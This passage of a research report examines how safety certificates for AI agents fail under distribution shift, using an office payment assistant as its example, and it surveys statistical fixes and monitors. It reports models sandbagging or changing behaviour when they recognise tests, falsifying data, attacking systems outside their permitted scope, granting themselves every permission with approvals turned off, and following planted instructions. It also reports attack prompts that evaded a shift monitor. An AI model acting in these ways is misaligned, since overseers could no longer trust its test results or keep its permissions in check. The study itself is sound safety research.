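The bound depends on the scores and not on the raw emails. If suppliers adopt a new invoice layout that doesn't affect the scores, the guarantee still holds, even if the emails look completely different. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability that a score falls below any single threshold. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows coverage to fall by 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1, while the new bound still supports 90% coverage. Developers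 can estimate this distance from samples, but estimating it to within 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take more than 100 million scores.

### New tasks and users

Li tested a calibrated network-traffic classifier on data from a different source. Its first stage produced a set of possible categories, using a threshold meant to leave out the true category at most 10% of the time. Li calibrated the classifier on one of two datasets and ran it on the other with the same weights and threshold, for six models in both directions. In all 12 combinations, the sets left out the true category for every one of the 2,000 samples. Accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 78%, so some models still usually ranked the true category first.

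The models had given their answers probabilities close to 100% on familiar traffic, so calibration produced a very strict threshold. For Qwen-3 32B, for example, a category needed a probability of at least 98.8% to be included. In one direction, the highest probability the model gave to any true category on the new traffic was 86.6%.

Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. A system that passes empty sets to a person would have done so almost every time, so despite its 100% error rate, the classifier would have been useless more than dangerous. Empty sets are also easy to notice without knowing the right answers. A shift in the other direction would be harder to spot, because nothing would look unusual if a new kind of fraudulent email got low risk scores and the office's guard let the payments through.

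### Users who search for failures

Most users introduce new situations by accident, but attackers search for inputs that make the assistant fail. If one email in a million in the test pool always fools the assistant, it adds only 10⁻⁶ to the certified failure rate. An attacker who finds that email can send it every time, making it a million times as common among the attacker's emails as in the test pool.

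The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in third-party content. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts. For attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI therefore reports results by the number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands them all.

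The card also warns that results on prompts designed to break earlier models don't represent those models' performance on ordinary traffic. Likewise, a low unsafe rate on ordinary traffic does not bound the rate under attack.

### Changes to the model or its tools

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour. The biosecurity organisation tested several configurations of the same underlying model in October and November 2026. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

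On those requests, the two variants behaved so differently that a certificate for one would give no information about the other. This update made the model safer, but developers can't assume that every update will. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also adjusted when both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before.

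A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. An office that relies on a hosted model may therefore not know when its certificate stops applying. Tools can also change unannounced, as when a payment service starts handling timeouts differently.

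### The agent's effect on its own inputs

In deployment nobody resets the mailbox between episodes, so the assistant's actions affect which emails it receives later. Suppose each false invoice it pays brings ten more from fraudsters, and it pays 5% of those. Each unsafe payment then leads directly to an average of half another unsafe payment, so the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the number expected if episodes were independent.

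An agent can also change its own permissions. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to set up a helper that would run every hour to monitor and fix failing code checks. The model enabled every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper. A judge might count this as one unsafe episode, but every later run of the helper would start with permissions that the original test didn't include.

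Guards add to the dependence because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. Bensalem and colleagues also list drift during deployment and multi-agent systems as open problems.

### Influence from other agents

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then kept the questions the same and added only an invented conversation in which other models gave their answers.

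| Other models' answers | True answer in the set (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| None shown | 90% |
| All give the same wrong answer | 74% |
| Mixed | 94% |
| All correct | 94% |

In one of three repetitions, Hu and Su found that the wrong answers caused the true answer to drop out of the set for 19.8% of questions and enter it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Coverage fell much more on questions where the true answer had only just made it into the set. For a predictor that averaged the four models, coverage of those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker can exploit this without knowing the right answers. When Hu and Su targeted the 10% of questions on which the predictor was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a developer who monitored only that figure could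 easily miss the attack.

They also tested a rule that lets the system act when only one answer remains in the set and otherwise asks a person. When the conversation changed the averaged predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

Because the questions did not change, their total variation distance was zero and their density ratio was 1. Both formulas still hold, but P and Q must describe everything the model reads, including messages from other agents. A team that compares only the office's incoming emails with the test emails would miss this kind of shift.

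Conversations in which everyone is confidently wrong are close to a worst case, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may resist such pressure better. OpenAI placed a message board with unauthorised instructions where its agents would find it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The distribution of its behaviour in testing then differs from that in deployment, even if the tasks are the same.

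*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes an experiment on two Anthropic models in a task that tempts them to cheat. The only change was a line at the start of the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. If a test included such a line and deployment didn't, Fable 5.2's measured cheating rate on this task would be about a fifth of its rate in deployment. The experiment used one contrived task and took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

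The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.25% on the rate for that task. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

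OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test in which an agent with a very hard or impossible hacking task could attack a system outside its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. According to the system card, models reasoned about how they were being graded or monitored far more often in this test than in simulated coding work. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming and suggests treating affected tests like tests whose contents the model saw in training. In separate work, OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning, so counting only the runs that mention a test may undercount it.

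The problem persists in newer models. According to Mowshowitz, one of the main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects during simulated security exercises, and that it often considered whether the exercise was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated, the test would overstate the danger. The institute has not yet established whether this happened. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. The model attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly.

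Statistics offers no correction for this, because a record gathered before deployment cannot bound behaviour that changes afterwards.

### Realistic tests and real traffic

Developers can reply that they partly cause these gaps themselves, and that tests built from real work would be much closer to deployment. OpenAI has tried this with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new last turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor flagged bad behaviour.

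| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with severe flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In the original traffic, which came from several models, only 0.76% of runs mentioned an evaluation. Models can therefore still sometimes recognise the simulation, but far less often than they recognise Apollo's tests. The comparison between the models is also fairly robust. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned an evaluation, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

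The absolute rate is less certain. If the tasks are independent draws and the monitor misses nothing, 34 flags give a 95% upper limit of about 0.08% for the last turns of such tasks. But if 1% of the runs that mentioned an evaluation would have been severe had the model believed the task was real, that alone would add about 0.1 percentage points, raising the rate to roughly two and a half times the measured rate.

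OpenAI's data also gives a minimum value of t for a good simulation. A language model compared each simulated run with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. It was therefore right 57.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. By the swapping argument of Barber and colleagues, no judge can pick the real run more than 1/2 + t − t²/2 of the time, so t is at least about 7.7%. Some of that distance arises because other models produced many of the original runs, and most of it probably has nothing to do with safety. But it still makes the limit ε + t at least 7.7%, more than 100 times the measured rate. That limit is too loose to justify relying on the simulation, so the justification has to come from evidence that the simulation is realistic.

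Real traffic from one group of users may also not represent another's. OpenAI describes the Codex results as a signal about internal use more than a measure of safety for outside customers.

The office can make the test closer to deployment by running its assistant on live mail and holding every payment until an employee has checked it. The test then uses the real emails, attackers and model version. If the emails are independent draws, the binomial limits apply directly to the rate of unsafe proposals on that period's mail. But holding the payments removes some of the assistant's effects on later emails, and next month's mail may be different.

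## Methods that correct or watch for distribution shift

Developers can correct for distribution shift if they know how deployment differs from the test. Otherwise, they can loosen the bound to allow for a shift or watch for signs of one. Each method replaces exchangeability with another assumption, and at unsafe rates of 10⁻³ and below, a small error in that assumption can throw the result off by more than the limit itself.

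### Reweighting the test cases

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration case a weight: the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability in the test. For the office assistant's guard, the developers choose the largest threshold τ at which

(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if calibration payment i is unsafe and the guard would let it through, and w is the weight of the new payment. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control.

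The expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, is again at most α if the weights are correct and only the inputs have changed. The assistant must behave as it did in the test when given the same email, so the method can't correct for a new model. It also can't correct for emails that could not have appeared in the test.

Uneven weights lower the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². Suppose 30 of 3,000 calibration cases involve foreign invoices, and their share of the mail then rises above 1%. The last column shows the smallest α at which the guard can allow any foreign invoice, even if no calibration payment was unsafe.

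| Foreign share in deployment | Weight of foreign cases | Weight of other cases | Effective sample size | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 3% | 3 | 0.98 | 2,883 | 0.10% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 119 | 1.6% |

With half the mail foreign, a level of 0.1% would take about 50,000 calibration cases.

A certificate with both ε and δ requires an extra step. The developers can keep each test episode with a probability proportional to its weight, which leaves a sample from the deployment distribution, and apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to that sample. In the 3% case they would keep about 1,000 of 3,000 episodes, and with no failures among them could certify a limit of 0.3%. In the 50% case they would keep about 60, and with no failures the limit would be 4.9%. If they can draw emails in the new proportions, running 2,995 new episodes takes much less work than reweighting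 old ones.

### Estimating weights for text

Developers have to estimate the weights because nobody knows the probability of a given email. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts and convert its odds into weights. They replace the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight to stop one unusual prompt from dominating.

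The experiments used 16 open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Each model was calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for a total of 272 subject pairs. The answer sets were meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that target on some pairs for every model, and short on more than half the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised the median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger answer sets, but some pairs still missed the target.

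Under distribution shift, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of the distances between calibration and deployment scores, which Barber and colleagues measure by swapping cases. At α = 10⁻³, that average would also have to be about 10⁻³ or less to keep the guarantee near that level, and developers can't check this without labels from deployment. Under Lin, Li and colleagues' formulas, a level of 10⁻³ also requires an effective sample size of at least 999, and up to about a million if the weights are very uneven.

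A large effective sample size can also be misleading. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reweighting on four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. For three of them, the estimation step separated old prompts from new ones so perfectly that every calibration case got the minimum permitted weight. Because the weights were all equal, the effective sample size was the largest possible, 300 out of 300, even though the method had corrected almost nothing.

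Compressing the prompts' representations to 32 numbers raised coverage for Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers, from 55.5% to 88.5% on a set of public jailbreak prompts, while the effective sample size fell to about 20. However, all of Leong's calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. This breaks the assumption that only the inputs change, so the measured improvement comes with no guarantee.

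### Changes in the mix of known groups

The problem is easier if deployment contains the same groups as the test in different proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate each group's share λₖ of the new cases. They then choose the lowest threshold q at which

Σ λₖ mₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α, summing over the groups,

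where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score at most q. One version estimates the shares separately for each new case, and another averages them over a batch. For the batch version, the proof requires the estimated shares to be right on average in every deployment mix that might occur.

They tested this on images from 26 groups, in 100 random mixes, with a target of 95%. Their methods reached the target in all mixes, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it in some. Calibrating for the hardest group also reached the target every time but was far too cautious. A third version doesn't require knowing the groups and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. It reached the target in most mixes, but no theorem supports it.

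At low levels, the main constraint is the number of cases in each group. If half the mail is foreign, a level of 0.1% requires about 600 foreign calibration cases alongside 2,970 others. Collecting those 600 directly is much easier than collecting 50,000 cases at random.

Certifying each group separately removes the need to estimate the groups' shares. If the unsafe rate is at most 0.1% in every group, it is at most 0.1% in any mix of them. Certifying ten groups at this rate takes about 53,000 clean episodes, which is feasible. The guarantee no longer holds if a new group appears or if a group itself changes, such as when a new kind of fraud appears among foreign invoices.

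### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

When developers replace the assistant's model, they cause the shift themselves. They then know the probability that each version gives to any action, so they don't have to estimate the weights. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. A policy here is a rule that gives a probability to each action a in situation x. The limited policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

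min( π_new(a | x), β π_old(a | x) ).

Suppose the old assistant pays a doubtful invoice immediately 1% of the time and otherwise asks an employee, while the new one pays immediately 20% of the time. With β = 5, the method caps the probability of immediate payment at 5%, and rescaling then raises it to 5.9%. A very small β reproduces the old assistant, and a very large β reproduces the new one.

The developers choose β as follows:

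1. Run the old policy and record each action and its loss, which is between 0 and B.
2. Start with a β so small that the limited policy matches the old one.
3. Weight each recorded action by its probability under the limited policy divided by its probability under the old one. Add a weight for the next, unknown action, set as high as it could be, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Check that the weighted average loss is at most α, assuming the next action has the maximum loss B.
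5. Raise β until the check fails, then use the last value that passed.

In use, the software draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ_old/π_new). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · s,

where s measures stability, roughly the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case is replaced by another. The extra term is small when α is large but serious when α is small. With α = 0.1%, B = 1 and s = 1%, the limit is 1.1%, eleven times the target. The guarantee is also marginal, and it assumes that the old policy's risk is at most α and that the mix of situations stays the same. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

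The experiments with policy control used risk levels of 20% and above. In one, a program chose which data to collect for three prediction tasks, and the method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Control kept that share near the chosen level, and targets somewhat above 60% slightly improved the designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A third experiment, on medical answers, tested a related method that filters out doubtful claims but does not limit a policy.

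Over a long agent episode, the weights can become as extreme as in importance sampling. Limiting each step separately doesn't solve this, because different early actions lead to different later situations. The method seems best suited to single decisions with a short list of options, such as whether to pay or ask, and poorly suited to levels near 10⁻³.

### Bounds for every distribution within a stated distance

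Developers who can't describe the shift can instead assume a limit on its size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, set conformal thresholds that hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. They show that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary one at a stricter level. One distance they use is half the chi-squared distance,

ρ = ½ Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x) − 1)²,

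where p and q are the probabilities of a case in testing and deployment. An unsafe rate of ε in the test can then rise to at most

ε + √(2ρε(1 − ε)).

For total variation distance t, the limit is ε + t, as given earlier. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also applies this limit to conformal thresholds. The table shows how quickly both limits grow.

| Distance | Certified at 1% | Certified at 0.1% | Certified at 0.01% |
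|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.001 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| t = 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| t = 0.1 | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.01% |
| ρ = 0.001 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 0.055% |
| ρ = 0.01 | 2.4% | 0.55% | 0.15% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 5.4% | 1.5% | 0.46% |

Longer testing can't reduce t, but it helps under the chi-squared limit. The developers need about 66,000 clean episodes instead of 2,995 to guarantee 0.1% in deployment with ρ = 0.01. However, the chi-squared distance is infinite if deployment contains anything that could not occur in the test, so the limit excludes new kinds of attack by assumption.

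Someone also has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues estimate plausible shifts from the data and describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic.

### Distances that measure how far cases move

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which cases have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use it to extend scenario optimization. If the distance is at most μ, then with the chosen confidence the risk in deployment is at most

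ε_R + μ/R,

where ε_R limits the chance that some change of size up to R would make a test case fail. The second term comes from Markov's inequality, by which at most a share μ/R of cases can move by more than R. The developers can try several values of R if they divide δ among them.

Their example draws 500 random points in a disk of radius 1 and finds the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The risk is the chance that a new point falls outside this shape. With μ = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the bound on this risk is 20.9%, and the worst shift they constructed gave a true risk of 11.8%. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound is 6.6% and the true risk under the worst constructed shift is 3.7%. Both bounds are therefore less than twice the risk that a bad shift can cause.

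They are still far from 10⁻³. In the second case the best R was 61 times μ, so the shift term alone was 1.6%. Reducing that term to 0.1% requires R to be 1,000 times μ, which means the design must withstand much larger changes. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) applies the same approach to the whole path of a physical system, so the steps may depend on each other. Agent transcripts lack a suitable measure of distance, since changing one digit of an account number can turn a safe payment into an unsafe one.

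A stricter assumption gives a better guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that the shift moves no case by more than η. Adding η to a conformal threshold then preserves the guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn. For example, if the shift changes no payment's risk score by more than 0.05, the office can lower its guard's threshold by 0.05 and keep the same limit on harm. This works at any error rate, including 10⁻³, but it causes more false alarms. The assumption fails if a new trick moves an unsafe payment's score from 0.9 to 0.1, and the developers would have no warning.

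### Adjusting after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, assumes nothing about the distribution. It changes the level after every decision:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if an unsafe payment got through and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The guard uses the threshold for level αₜ and blocks everything when αₜ is zero or less. It becomes stricter after an error and slightly looser after each decision without one.

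The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments over T decisions, which gives Σ(errₜ − α) = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with the last level taken at t = T. That level can't fall below −γ, because a guard that blocks everything makes no errors. The average error is therefore at most

α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of emails, even one chosen by an attacker, and needs no confidence level. With α = α₁ = 0.1% and γ = 0.01, at most 11 unsafe payments can get through in 10,000 decisions.

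However, an unsafe payment in the first decision would make this guard block roughly the next 900 payments. With γ = 0.0001, it would adjust less after each unsafe payment, but up to 21 unsafe payments could get through, and the first 11 decisions could all be unsafe. The guarantee also holds if the risk score is useless, because the guard can always meet it by blocking payments.

The method learns only from errors that have already happened, so it can't prevent the first irreversible one. It also needs prompt feedback on whether each payment it allowed was unsafe, but an office may not discover a fraud for weeks. It suits frequent, minor mistakes, such as false alarms, much better than large losses.

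### Watching for a change

A monitor can compare incoming cases with the test cases without waiting for labels. A conformal test martingale does this by betting, as the sequential tests for unsafe rates do. It ranks each new score among the reference scores to get a p-value p, which is small for unusual scores. It then multiplies its wealth by κp^(κ−1). If nothing has changed, this factor averages at most 1, so large wealth is evidence of a shift.

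Leong uses κ = 0.3 and 500 reference scores. A score in the middle of the range cuts the wealth to roughly a half or a third, while the most extreme score multiplies it by about 14. The monitor runs 50 overlapping tests so that a long quiet period doesn't use up all its wealth. It raises an alarm when the wealth of any test reaches 1,000, which takes at least three extreme scores. Because the monitor keeps reusing the same reference scores, Leong does not claim a proven limit on false alarms. False alarms occurred in 0% to 1% of streams, but these streams were resampled from the reference scores.

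The main experiment used a simpler monitor, which uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Each of 800 streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. Every stream eventually set off an alarm, but in 106 cases the alarm came before the change or a matching stream without a change also set one off. The table shows the average number of prompts between the change and the alarm, and how often streams without a change set off an alarm.

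| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

The false-alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts. An office that handles 10,000 emails a month has about 20 such streams, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each month would be 33% to 86%. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

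These delays apply when every prompt after the switch is new. In simulations where only 20% of prompts were new, the same monitor detected the change after about 365 prompts, of which about 73 were new. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts, of which about 37 were new. If a new kind of email made up 0.1% of the mail, it would take about 37,000 emails for even 37 of the new kind to arrive, and the weaker signal would probably delay the alarm further.

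A monitor can also miss a change completely. Leong tested the monitor on DeBERTa's scores for 22 attack prompts optimised to make DeBERTa score harmful content as safe. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the attacks had moved the scores toward those of harmless prompts.

### When an alarm should withdraw a certificate

A known change to the model, its tools or its permissions should suspend the certificate immediately, even without an alarm. A score alarm is weaker evidence, since it shows that the inputs have changed but not that the agent has become less safe. The certificate still holds for the test distribution, but the office no longer has good reason to apply it to current mail. After such an alarm, it seems sensible to stop irreversible actions, label a sample of recent episodes, and restore the certificate only after a new test on current mail or evidence that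 the alarm was false.

An alarm based on actual unsafe payments tests the certificate more directly, but it can't sound before the first one. A single unsafe payment contradicts a limit of 0.1% at the 5% level only if it occurs within the first 51 episodes. In a betting test designed to detect a rise to 1%, each unsafe payment multiplies the wealth by 10 and each safe episode reduces it by about 0.9%. The wealth starts at 1 and reaches 20 if two unsafe payments occur within about the first 178 episodes. Otherwise, reaching 20 takes at least three unsafe payments.

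The expected number of unsafe events before an alarm is the delay multiplied by the new unsafe rate. If the office's mail changed completely and the assistant failed on half the new emails, a delay of 40 episodes would mean about 20 unsafe payments, and a delay of 94 would mean about 47. The certified rate of 0.1% allows an average of ten unsafe payments a month.

Holding payments can prevent these losses. An office with 10,000 episodes a month handles about 330 a day. With a one-day hold, even the alarm with the longest average delay in the table would usually sound before the first of those payments left the account. A hold wouldn't help against a single fraudulent email, because one unusual score is not enough to set off the alarm.
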